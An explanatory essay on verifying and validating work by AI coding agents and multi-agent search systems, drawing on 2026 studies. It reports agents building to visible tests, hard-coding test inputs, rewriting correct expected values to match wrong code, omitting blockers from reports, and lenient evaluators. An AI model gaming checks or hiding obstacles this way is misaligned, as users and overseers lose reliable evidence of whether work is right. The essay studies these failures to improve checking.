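The Claude agent's better runs had a drawback too. The three libraries it built without access to the tests each included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests. None of its six runs with access included a publishing file or any tests of its own.

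The study covered one task, two agents and 18 runs, using models that their makers have since replaced. The researchers argue that a well-controlled case can establish, without a large sample, that a failure happens. That is reasonable, and the ablation makes this case unusually clear, but the study can't show how often agents fail in the same way on other kinds of software.

### Other experiments with visible tests

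Larger studies have found related problems. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores, which a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a compiler.

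That gap doesn't isolate the effect of showing the tests, because combining features is also harder than implementing them one at a time. A comparison in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, comes closer. In its optimization tasks, the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The versions the agents selected gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and only 1.8 on the hidden ones.

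*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) found no such gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small services five times, working from precise specifications and a few visible tests. All 15 programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. The programs were much smaller than an operating system, so the result fits the trend in SpecBench. It also suggests that a strong model with a clear, modest task can use visible tests without building only for them.

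### Tests that agents choose for themselves

When the tests were hidden, Microsoft's agents had to devise their own, and they did this badly. They wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and barely tested the table as a user would use it. Only one agent considered a fuller test in an automated browser, but it decided that its unit tests "cover the logic" and delivered a library with 33 behaviours missing.

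Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined this weakness in finite element code, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. Six models wrote programs for 17 tasks, using two agent systems that let them run and revise their code. Of 926 submitted programs, 249 (27%) disagreed with reference results. The researchers then looked at how the agents had checked those 249:

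| Weakness | Share of failed programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Too few situations tested** | 73.1% | An agent tested a 3D program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape. |
| **Checks too general** | 70.3% | An agent relied on symmetry and other properties that an incorrect program can also have. |
| **Same error in code and test** | 28.5% | An agent misread a material property and used the misreading to calculate the expected answer. |
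| **Test changed to fit the code** | 12.0% | An agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong result. |
| **Code changed after testing** | 6.0% | An agent revised a formula after its last test and submitted the untested version. |
| **Tests too lenient** | 4.4% | An agent allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass. |

A program can have several weaknesses, so the shares add up to more than 100%. AI models assigned the labels. The first three agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 programs, and a fourth settled the rest. The smaller percentages are therefore rough, but poor coverage and overly general checks are common enough that some mislabelling wouldn't change the main result.

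Unlike Microsoft's agents, which passed an accurate outside check but neglected something it didn't cover, the finite element agents passed their own checks and got the specified calculation wrong. Their programs failed verification against the real specification, so the problem wasn't a gap between verification and validation, though a user who saw only a list of passed tests couldn't tell the difference.

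An agent that has misunderstood the task will write tests that expect the wrong answers, so having it write more tests wouldn't help. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests stop being independent evidence when AI writes both the tests and the code. Users then have to check both whether the code works and whether the tests express what they wanted.

Skill at programming doesn't guarantee skill at testing either. When Hamdi and colleagues asked models for a single answer with no chance to run code, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate at programming, 87.1%. But only 49.9% of its tests both accepted correct programs and rejected faulty ones, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which did best on tests.

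In ordinary software, an agent's own test results can be almost uninformative. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend features in several stages. When an agent's last tests passed, its code passed the hidden tests for that stage's new behaviour 52.7% of the time. When its last tests failed, the figure was still 45.2%. Agents dismissed 321 of 367 such failures as old or unrelated, but they had run the same test on the earlier code to check in only 23 of those cases.

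### How much of a check to reveal

An outside check can help coding agents without revealing what it tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 programming requests, with each request building on the code from the one before. The agents completed 51% of the chains unaided. Completion rose to 59% when the agents were told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair their work.

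Naming the failing test in the message raised the share of mistakes that agents fixed from between a tenth and a third to between a quarter and a half. But Microsoft's agents had only test names and results, and that was enough for them to build for the test suite.

Sion and April propose giving the agent a counterexample instead: an input, the wrong result and the requirement it violates, but never the test itself. The agent then has something specific to repair without learning everything the checker tests. Their experiment couldn't show whether this prevents building to the test, because the agent's programs were already correct. Microsoft's audit would also need protection if agents knew about it, since a single call from the demo to a library part can be enough for the audit to count that part as used. An audit that disabled the library and reran the tests would be harder to pass with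 a token call.

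## Search subagents that answered the wrong question

Microsoft's coding agents each worked alone, so the agent that read the task also carried it out. Many AI systems now divide the work among several agents. An agent called the orchestrator receives the user's request, splits it into parts, and gives each part to a subagent with written instructions, called a brief. It then combines the results. If the orchestrator misunderstands the request, a subagent can follow its brief exactly and the user will still get a wrong answer. Web search is useful for studying this problem because researchers can look up the right answer and trace where a wrong one came from.

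### Delegation on the V-model

Suppose a user wants to know when five novels first came out. The work fits the V-model as follows:

| Left side, from the top down | What it contains for the search | Right-side check that refers to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stakeholder needs** | The user's request for the release years of five novels | **Validation:** the combined answer gives the years of the novels the user meant. |
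| **System requirements** | The orchestrator's plan to look up each title separately and list the years | **System verification:** the answer has a year for every entry in the plan. |
| **Derived requirements** | Five briefs, one for each title | **Part verification:** each subagent's report answers its brief. |

Treating the request as the need is a simplification, since a request is already a translation of what somebody wants.

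The brief matters so much because a subagent often has nothing else to go on. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory (2026)* describes a working system that translates a branch of mathematical physics into Lean. Its subagents can't see the orchestrator's conversation and act only on the instructions, notes and files they receive. They can't look up what the user originally asked for, whereas an engineer designing a lock for a fire exit can call the engineer responsible for the whole exit.

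Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, measured one effect of this isolation. They had AI models build agents for business tasks in a system where an orchestrator dealt with the customer and a coding subagent saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields didn't reach the subagent. A subagent that has to guess a field name is like the models that failed the pylint tests because nobody had told them what to call a function.

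Validation can start before any subagent does. A person or another agent can compare each brief with the user's request, then check whether the five briefs together cover it. The same kind of check, comparing derived requirements with their source, could have saved Mars Polar Lander. It requires a written plan. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize "pseudo-orchestration", in which the orchestrator does most of the reasoning internally and never produces a breakdown of the task that anyone could verify. In their system, a language model first writes out the subtasks and their dependencies, and ordinary scheduling software then runs them.

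Advice on writing briefs tends to concentrate on the lower levels of the V. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends stating the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the format of the reply, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. This is good advice, and most of it helps a subagent meet its brief. But an orchestrator could follow all of it and still ask the wrong question, because the list doesn't include the user's own words.

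### One agent compared with several

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether delegation makes search more accurate. There is good reason to expect that it would, because language models often become less accurate as their input grows. A single agent that looks up five books accumulates web pages about all five. With delegation, each subagent reads only the pages about its own book, and the orchestrator receives only the subagents' final answers.

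The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, all from 2025. In the delegated setups, the same model served as orchestrator and subagent. The questions were about the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they received the prize, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products that had won a design award. Each kind had two versions, one about facts older than the models' training cutoffs and one about facts from 2025 or 2026.

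| Setup | How it works | Average accuracy, older facts | Average accuracy, newer facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tools** | The model answers from memory. | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| **Single agent** | One agent searches the web itself. | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| **Optional delegation** | The orchestrator answers from memory or delegates. | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| **Forced delegation** | The orchestrator delegates every item. | 0.77 | 0.66 |

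Forced delegation made no difference on average for older facts, but it lowered scores by nine percentage points for newer ones. A shortage of searches can't explain the drop, because the orchestrator had twice the single agent's search budget. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages, while the orchestrator could call subagents 10 times, with two searches and three pages per call.

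The results are good evidence that delegation can do serious damage, but weaker evidence that it usually does, because the loss varied widely between models. GPT-5 fell from 0.91 to 0.60 on new books and from 0.89 to 0.35 on new growth rates. These two results account for more than half of the average loss, and the gap across the other 14 combinations of model and question type is only about four points. The samples of new facts were also small, with 20 prompts about books and 12 about Nobel prizes.

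### A novel that became a song

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and also the title of an older song. When GPT-5 had to find the release year, it told its subagent to look up "the song" by the band Lord Huron. The subagent correctly replied that the song came out in 2015.

The subagent passed verification because 2015 is the right answer to its brief, but the user wanted the year of the novel and got a wrong answer. In the terms used for the fire door, the domain assumption was that the brief named what the user had in mind. A more thorough search would only have given the subagent more evidence for 2015.

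GPT-5 often made this kind of mistake with new books. Stojanovska and colleagues used an AI model to compare each brief with the original request and list every detail the orchestrator had added. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 added a detail about what kind of work a title was, the detail was correct 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for newer ones. GPT-5 drew correct details from memory for familiar titles, but it seems to have confused unfamiliar titles with something familiar that had the same or a similar name.

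The error came partly from an ambiguous request. The prompts asked for the release year of "each of the following" and listed the titles, apparently without saying they were books, since the researchers counted "book" and "novel" as details the orchestrator had added. Reading *The Night We Met* as a song is therefore a defensible interpretation, much like Aletheia's choice of the wrong convolution.

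But the single agent received the same ambiguous request and did far better. It also added wrong details to its first searches, though less often, with GPT-5 guessing the kind of work correctly 63% of the time for new books. It could recover because a single agent sees both the original list and the search results. When a novel turns up, it can drop its guess that the work is a song, while a subagent whose brief specifies a song has no reason to do so.

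A subagent can follow a mistaken brief even when its search results reveal the mistake. GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked a subagent for the year of "the most notable film or short film" titled exactly *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 put that year in its final answer. Unlike the answer about the song, this one failed verification as well as validation, because a guess doesn't answer the brief. It would have been useful for the subagent to reply that it had found no such film but had found a new novel with that title.

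Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would prevent these errors, but it would also remove some helpful details. In one brief, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book.

The researchers' own method suggests a better check. Their AI judge needed no knowledge of the books to detect that "song" and "Lord Huron" were missing from the request. An orchestrator could make the same comparison before it sends a brief and treat each added detail as a guess to confirm, for instance with one quick search for the title alone. Many of the additions would be correct, so rejecting every altered brief would be a nuisance.

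### What the reports left out

Information can also be lost on the way back up the V. Many websites block automated visitors, and in one case the World Bank's site blocked a subagent that the orchestrator had sent to find a growth rate. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator sent more requests that were blocked too.

On items where a site had refused access, single agents still found the right answer about 73% of the time, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the setups ran into blocked pages on different items and the delegated ones did so more often. Still, a plausible explanation is that a single agent sees the page fail and can look elsewhere, while an orchestrator sees only what the subagent includes in its report.

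A subagent's report may omit an obstacle and still meet its brief if the brief required only a number. But the next reader can't tell whether the number came from the official source or from somewhere else after the official source failed. Verifying the report against the brief won't reveal this unless the brief requires that information.

More recent models have a related weakness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra in most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The tests concern what a model tells the person or program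 that gave it a task, and an orchestrator depends on the same honesty from its subagents.

Orchestrators sometimes reject correct answers. A gpt-oss subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022 and wrote, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators questioned or rejected only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, so overruling can explain very little of the lost accuracy. They more often sent the same task out again after receiving a correct answer, doing so for 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones. These repeats mostly waste searches, although a second answer can be useful when the orchestrator cannot judge the first.

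Researchers had described most of these problems before. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures of earlier multi-agent systems into 14 types in three groups. The search experiment contains examples of all three:

| Group of failures | Example from the search experiment |
|---|---|
| **Specification and system design** | The orchestrator's instructions call for one subproblem per subagent, but it puts five books into a single brief. |
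| **Misalignment between agents** | A subagent doesn't mention a blocked page, or an orchestrator disregards a correct answer. |
| **Checking the result** | An orchestrator accepts 1913 for a title without confirming which work the year belongs to. |

Developers have since replaced the models behind those earlier systems, so the frequencies Cemri and colleagues found are weak evidence about current systems. The categories remain more useful, and they show why it is hard to assign a failure to one agent. The song could count as a bad specification, a subagent's failure to ask for clarification, or a missing final check, and fixing any one of these might have worked.

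### Instructions that barely helped

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two simple remedies, one of which was telling agents not to repeat a search in different words. This instruction had essentially no effect, as the share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7% for Qwen and rose from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

The other was to tell subagents to report any page they couldn't open, with its address. On new growth rates, the results were:

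| Model and setup | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5, optional delegation** | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| **GPT-5, forced delegation** | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| **gpt-oss, optional delegation** | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| **gpt-oss, forced delegation** | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

With only 30 prompts per score, most of these changes are small enough to be chance. The safest reading is that the instruction left most of GPT-5's gap in place. OpenAI had more success with its instructions in Codex, but it measured whether a model mentions an obstacle, and an orchestrator also has to respond sensibly to the obstacle.

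Passing each subagent's full search record to the orchestrator would restore the missing information, but it would also fill the orchestrator's context with the web pages that delegation was supposed to keep out. As a compromise, each subagent could send a shorter report with its answer, the source, how it interpreted the question and any page that failed. The experiment didn't test this or sending the user's original request with each brief.

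### Where delegation helped

Delegation improved some results considerably. Qwen, the smallest of the four models, did better under forced delegation than alone in six of eight conditions. Its accuracy rose from 0.82 to 1.00 on older Nobel prizes and by 25 percentage points on new products. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.89 on older products and from 0.68 to 0.73 on new growth rates. A small model may gain more from short contexts because long ones confuse it more, though the experiment didn't isolate the reason.

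Forced delegation also kept orchestrators from answering from memory, which could be wrong. When delegation was optional, they answered 21% of items without searching. In that setting, gpt-oss recalled the year of *The Room on Rue Amélie* as 2021 and named the wrong author. When it had to delegate, it gave the correct year, 2018.

The models in this experiment are more than a year old, and newer ones have given mixed results. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 166 office tasks such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation. Delegation made most of the open-weight models more successful and faster, but more expensive. It made the closed models more expensive and less successful. Ding and colleagues attribute the gains to subagents working in parallel and to the lighter load on the main agent,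 and the losses to unnecessary, redundant or unverified delegation. Their annotators judged that the main agent could handle 77 of the tasks efficiently by itself, so delegating well depends largely on recognizing when not to delegate.

The division between open and closed models probably isn't a general rule, since gpt-oss, an open-weight model, usually lost accuracy in the search experiment.

Srivastava and colleagues found that losing context between orchestrator and coder hurt weaker models more and didn't hurt the strongest. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7% in their divided system and 51.7% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, using about the same amount of text. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the divided system and 33.3% in OpenAI's Codex. The handover is only one possible reason for GPT-5.5's result, because the systems also differ in other ways, such as how well their tools suit each model. But the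 Opus 5 scores suggest that a capable orchestrator can write briefs that leave out little of importance, at least for software.

### How small losses multiply

A system that rarely loses the user's meaning in a single handover can still lose much of it over a whole task. Suppose, using invented figures, a request has five branches, each with its own subagent, and the user needs all five to succeed. Each branch must preserve the user's meaning through three handovers: from the request to the plan, from the plan to the brief, and from the subagent's report to the combined answer. Each handover does so with probability 0.95, and each subagent meets its brief with probability 0.98.

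Somebody who checks only whether the subagents met their briefs would expect all five to succeed with probability

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

The user's chance of getting what they asked for is

(0.95³ × 0.98)⁵ ≈ 0.84⁵ ≈ 0.42

The local checks are accurate, and the 90% figure correctly measures how often all the briefs are met, but it leaves out 15 handovers.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that every handover and subagent succeeds or fails independently. That is unlikely, because one orchestrator writes all five briefs and may misread the request in the same way each time. If all five branches share a single first handover, the user's chance of a completely correct answer rises to 51%. If the branches always succeeded or failed together, it would be 84%. Shared mistakes therefore make a completely correct answer more likely, but when something does go wrong, more of the answer is wrong.

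The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake later and that four correct branches out of five are useless. A user with a list of five books may be happy with four correct years. But 0.84 per branch is generous compared with the search experiment, where forced delegation got 66% of the newer facts right.

Now add a check that finds 80% of the altered meanings within its reach, never objects to a sound one, and leads to a successful repair each time. The benefit depends on which documents the check compares:

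| Check | Handovers it covers in each branch | Chance that all five branches succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **None beyond the briefs** | 0 | 42% |
| **Each brief against the plan** | 1 | 51% |
| **Each brief against the original request** | 2 | 63% |
| **The combined answer against the original request** | 3 | 78% |

Comparing a brief with the request covers both steps, whereas comparing it with the plan can't reveal that the plan was wrong. Both comparisons take about the same effort, because the request is usually short. None of these checks can raise the result above 90%, because they don't catch a subagent that answers the right question incorrectly, for example by giving the wrong year for the right novel.

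The final check does best in this table because it covers everything, but fixing an error at that point means repeating the search, while a bad brief takes almost no effort to rewrite before the search begins. The check also works only if the combined answer includes enough detail to show the error. If the answer is a bare list of years, the checker can't tell that "2015" belongs to a song.

The 80% figure is optimistic if the evaluator agent shares the orchestrator's assumptions. An evaluator that also mistakes *The Night We Met* for a song may approve the brief.

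### What faithful agents can guarantee

The problem would not disappear even if every agent were faithful, meaning that it sincerely tried to do what the agent above it wanted and reported honestly on the result. Faithfulness still helps. The combined answer meets the request if every subagent meets its brief, the briefs together imply the plan, and the plan implies the request. Faithful agents won't violate these conditions on purpose, and a checker can assume their reports are honest and concentrate on mistakes.

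But the guarantee holds only if the implications are true, and sincerity can't make them true. Nothing in the song suggests that GPT-5 was trying to do anything but help. It lacked a fact about the world and didn't detect that the fact was missing.

A set of briefs can also fail even when each one is faithful. Suppose a user wants to rank four countries by economic growth. One subagent takes its figure from the World Bank, and another uses a government's first estimate, which statisticians later revise. Both figures accurately answer a brief that asks for "the growth rate", but the ranking may be wrong. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, makes the general point that failures often arise from how the parts work together, so evidence about each part doesn't establish that the whole system works. The engineer with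 a 12-volt panel and a 24-volt lock has the same problem. The remedy in both cases is a requirement that applies to all the parts, such as a single source for every growth figure.

An orchestrator can't pass on requirements it never learned. In the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, a simulated customer described the task broadly and revealed the details only when asked. Claude Opus 5 uncovered only 65% of the requirements, so even subagents that followed its instructions perfectly would have built a system that met about two thirds of what the customer wanted.

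Some requirements are also hard to put in a brief. Mirto and colleagues give "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that is partial and depends on the situation. A subagent given such an instruction has to judge what is appropriate, and its judgement may differ from the user's.

The request may not match the need either. Suppose the user wants the release years to decide which novels qualify for a prize, and the prize goes by the date of British publication. The agents could find the correct year of first publication for all five books, with every handover accurate, and the user might still enter the wrong novel. Only asking the user what the list is for would reveal the mismatch.

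Delegation also raises the question of whom a subagent should be faithful to. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the delegator, who assigns a task, from the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. In a chain of agents, these can be different parties. The subagent that looked up the song failed its principal by being faithful to its delegator.

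The subagent couldn't notice the conflict because it had never seen the request. Subagents could notice such conflicts if each were sent the user's original words and allowed to question a brief that doesn't seem to fit them. The extra text would lengthen every subagent's context, and some subagents may start working on the whole request instead of their own part. These drawbacks would be small for a list of five titles. If the subagent had searched for any of the other four, it might have learned that the user was asking about novels.

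## An agent that checks other agents' work

Some systems use a separate agent to check the work. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system in which one Claude agent plans an application, a second builds it and a third tests it, all from a request of one to four sentences. The third agent became fairly good at telling whether the application matched the plan, but the system has no step in which the user confirms that the plan is right.

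### Planner, generator and evaluator

Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, explains how he built the system at Anthropic after noticing that agents confidently praise their own mediocre work. It runs as follows:

1. The planner expands the request into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious and to look for places to add AI features. He also told it to leave out technical details, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it.
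2. The generator picks a feature for the next stage, or "sprint", and proposes what to build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract".
3. The generator writes the code and checks its own work.
4. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database.
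5. The evaluator grades the sprint for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, taking into account the faults it found. If any grade is below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of what to repair.

The agents communicate through files, so the specification and the contracts exist in writing and a person can read them.

Rajasekaran tried the system on a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images of characters and objects), character behaviours and a mode for playing the game. The planner expanded this into 16 features over ten sprints, adding features such as animation, music, an AI level designer and links for sharing finished games. The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria.

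### Which steps verify and which validate

| Step | Comparison | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| **The planner writes the specification** | None | Neither, since this step only defines the product |
| **The evaluator reviews a contract** | The contract with the planner's specification | Validation of derived requirements |
| **The generator checks its own work** | The code with the contract | Verification |
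| **The evaluator operates the application** | The application's behaviour with the contract | Verification |
| **The evaluator grades design and quality** | The application with Rajasekaran's written standards | Verification against a description of one person's taste |
| **Rajasekaran tries the finished program** | The program with what he wanted | Validation |

Rajasekaran writes that the evaluator reviewed each contract to make sure the generator was "building the right thing", which is almost Boehm's question for validation. The review is useful, but the evaluator used the planner's specification to decide what was right. The evaluator also clicked through the application as a user would, which resembles validation, but it compared what it saw with the contract.

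The arrangement therefore relies on the domain assumption that the planner's specification describes what the user wants. That assumption was fairly safe in this test because the user was Rajasekaran himself, who had instructed the planner to be ambitious and include AI features. He found that the built-in AI sped up his work.

Suppose instead that a teacher types the same sentence because she wants a program for a class of ten-year-olds. She may not want her pupils to publish their games or send prompts to an AI model. The evaluator will still fail the sprint if the generator leaves out the sharing links, and it will pass links that work perfectly even though the teacher then has to remove them. A stricter evaluator wouldn't help her, because it would enforce the unwanted feature more reliably.

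The planner is still useful because a one-sentence request leaves nearly everything unspecified. Rajasekaran's earlier system required the user to write a detailed specification, but most people find it easier to correct a draft than to write one. When he tried the generator without a planner, it built applications with fewer features.

The system could keep the planner and pause to show the user the planner's list of features. In a later run that Rajasekaran reported, planning took 4.7 minutes and cost $0.46 of the $124.70 total. A user who rejected the plan at that point would have avoided more than 99% of the cost.

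### What the evaluator caught and missed

Rajasekaran gave the same request to a single agent for comparison. It took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its central feature didn't work. The characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a game he could play. This is only one pair of runs, and the full system also had a planner, contracts and 22 times the budget, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

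The evaluator's reports are better evidence of its value. Three of the faults it found were:

| Criterion in the contract | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the rectangle tool fills an area with tiles. | Tiles appear only where the drag starts and ends. |
| The user can select and delete a character's starting point. | The delete key requires two settings, but clicking on the character changes only one. |
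| A command to the server reorders the frames of an animation. | The server tries to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returns an error. |

Each of these departs from a written criterion. Rajasekaran found different problems when he used the program. He had no indication that he should create sprites and characters before filling a level. His character landed on a platform and overlapped it, then reached a wall too high to jump over and couldn't go further. A level editor can meet a criterion about placing walls and still produce a level that nobody can finish, and a person discovers this by trying to play it. He also found small layout problems and ordinary bugs in features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly.

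The evaluator was much worse in early runs. It found real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, and it tested only superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before he found its grading reasonable. In effect, he validated the evaluator against his own judgement. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* also notes that human oversight remains important for calibrating such a system.

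*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, reports similar leniency in evaluator agents. The agents often read the code without running it, or tested single functions without checking that the whole program worked. Some repaired the generator's code before grading it. Others ran the project's existing tests instead of writing their own, or excused a failure by arguing that the program's different behaviour was acceptable.

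The team measured its evaluators on 104 programming tasks, with up to four attempted programs for each. It counted how often an evaluator's top-rated program also did best on the original project's tests. The rate rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions of the instructions. A fifth version, with longer lists of rules and prohibited commands, reduced it to 59.6%.

An evaluator can also be made too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can lead AI reviewers to report errors in correct code. In a system like Anthropic's, a false report can cause the generator to try to repair something that already works.

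### What changed with a stronger model

The game maker ran on Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints and let the generator build the whole application before the evaluator graded it. He tested this version by asking it for a music production program that runs in a browser.

The evaluator still found important gaps. After the first round, it reported that users couldn't drag pieces of music along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After the second, it reported that the record button switched on and off but didn't record anything. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator was less useful for judging how the music sounded.

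The three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39, and the two further rounds of building that followed the reports cost $42.77. Because the evaluation had been moved to the end, the first report came only after two hours and $71 of building. Such late feedback is a familiar weakness of the V-model.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do the task reliably alone, but that it had become an unnecessary expense for easier tasks. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) makes the same point about all the software around a model, which it says contains assumptions about what the model can't do that become outdated as models improve.

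This reasoning applies better to verification than to validation. A stronger generator violates the specification less often, so the evaluator has fewer mistakes to find. It may also be better at guessing what a typical user wants. But the teacher's sentence contains nothing about whether pupils may publish their games, so even a stronger generator has to guess.

### Whether a related model can check the work

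Rajasekaran argues for a separate evaluator mainly because he found it much easier to make a separate agent sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. A separate agent also starts without the conversation in which the generator justified its decisions.

The evidence that a fresh start helps by itself is weak. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of Claude's work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and had Claude review them. On a measure combining the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct, Claude scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

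Using a different model helped more. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. Song also planted the errors, and Claude didn't see the request in the new sessions, so the experiment can't show whether a reviewer would notice that the builder had misread a request.

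The main objection to Anthropic's arrangement is that the planner and the evaluator may both make that kind of misreading, because all three agents were Claude. Slides from UT Austin describe a small demonstration in which six agents, five using Claude models and one using GPT-5.5, each wrote a program from the same vague description. The program had to accept or refuse requests according to how much capacity they needed, but the description didn't say whether a request that needed more than the total capacity was an error or merely a refusal. The six programs agreed when they ran on the same 22 events. The slides attribute this to shared conventions and warn that "agreement did not define correctness".

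Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared errors weaken agreement. They asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers and calculated the correlation between the judges' errors. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined evidence is worth about as much as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. Their main group of ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right much more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4. The formula measures how much independent information the judges supply, not how often their majority is right. On one of the two datasets, these three judges had the most accurate majority of all the groups.

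Choosing a model from another company may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors within a company, but both studies found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to point the other way. Three leading models checked whether agents' work met the items on a grading list, and their sets of errors overlapped by 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. Whether that is low depends on how often the judges were wrong. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, chance alone gives an overlap of about 4%, so 21% would indicate many shared errors. If each is wrong on 30%, chance gives about 18%. The study does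 show that the judges applied different standards. Some accepted partial evidence, while others added requirements that weren't on the list, and GPT-5.4 was especially strict about code.

The causes of shared errors are uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge made errors in the same places. It lists overly literal reading, unstated conventions and similar training among the possible reasons, but its data can't show which of them caused the errors.

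A second model is therefore useful for finding bugs, but its approval is weak evidence that the builder understood the request. An evaluator needs information that the builder lacked, and when the question is what the user meant, that information has to come from the user.

### Two meanings of "remove duplicates"

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, proposes using AI to turn a user's informal request into checkable specifications and then consulting the user about them. He gives the example of a user who asks for a program to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or it could remove every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. An AI model typically writes the first program, and if the user meant the second, the code will still look right and run without errors.

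He uses two properties to judge a specification. It is sound if it never rejects a correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Suppose the user wanted [1, 3, 4]:

| Specification | [1, 3, 4], the right result | [1, 2, 3, 4] | Empty list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No number appears twice in the result.** | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Sound but incomplete |
| **The result has one copy of every number in the list.** | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Neither |
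| **The result has exactly the numbers that appear once in the list.** | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Both |

Engineers can estimate both properties before anyone writes the program. They take inputs with known correct results and check that the specification accepts those results. They then alter the results and count how many it rejects.

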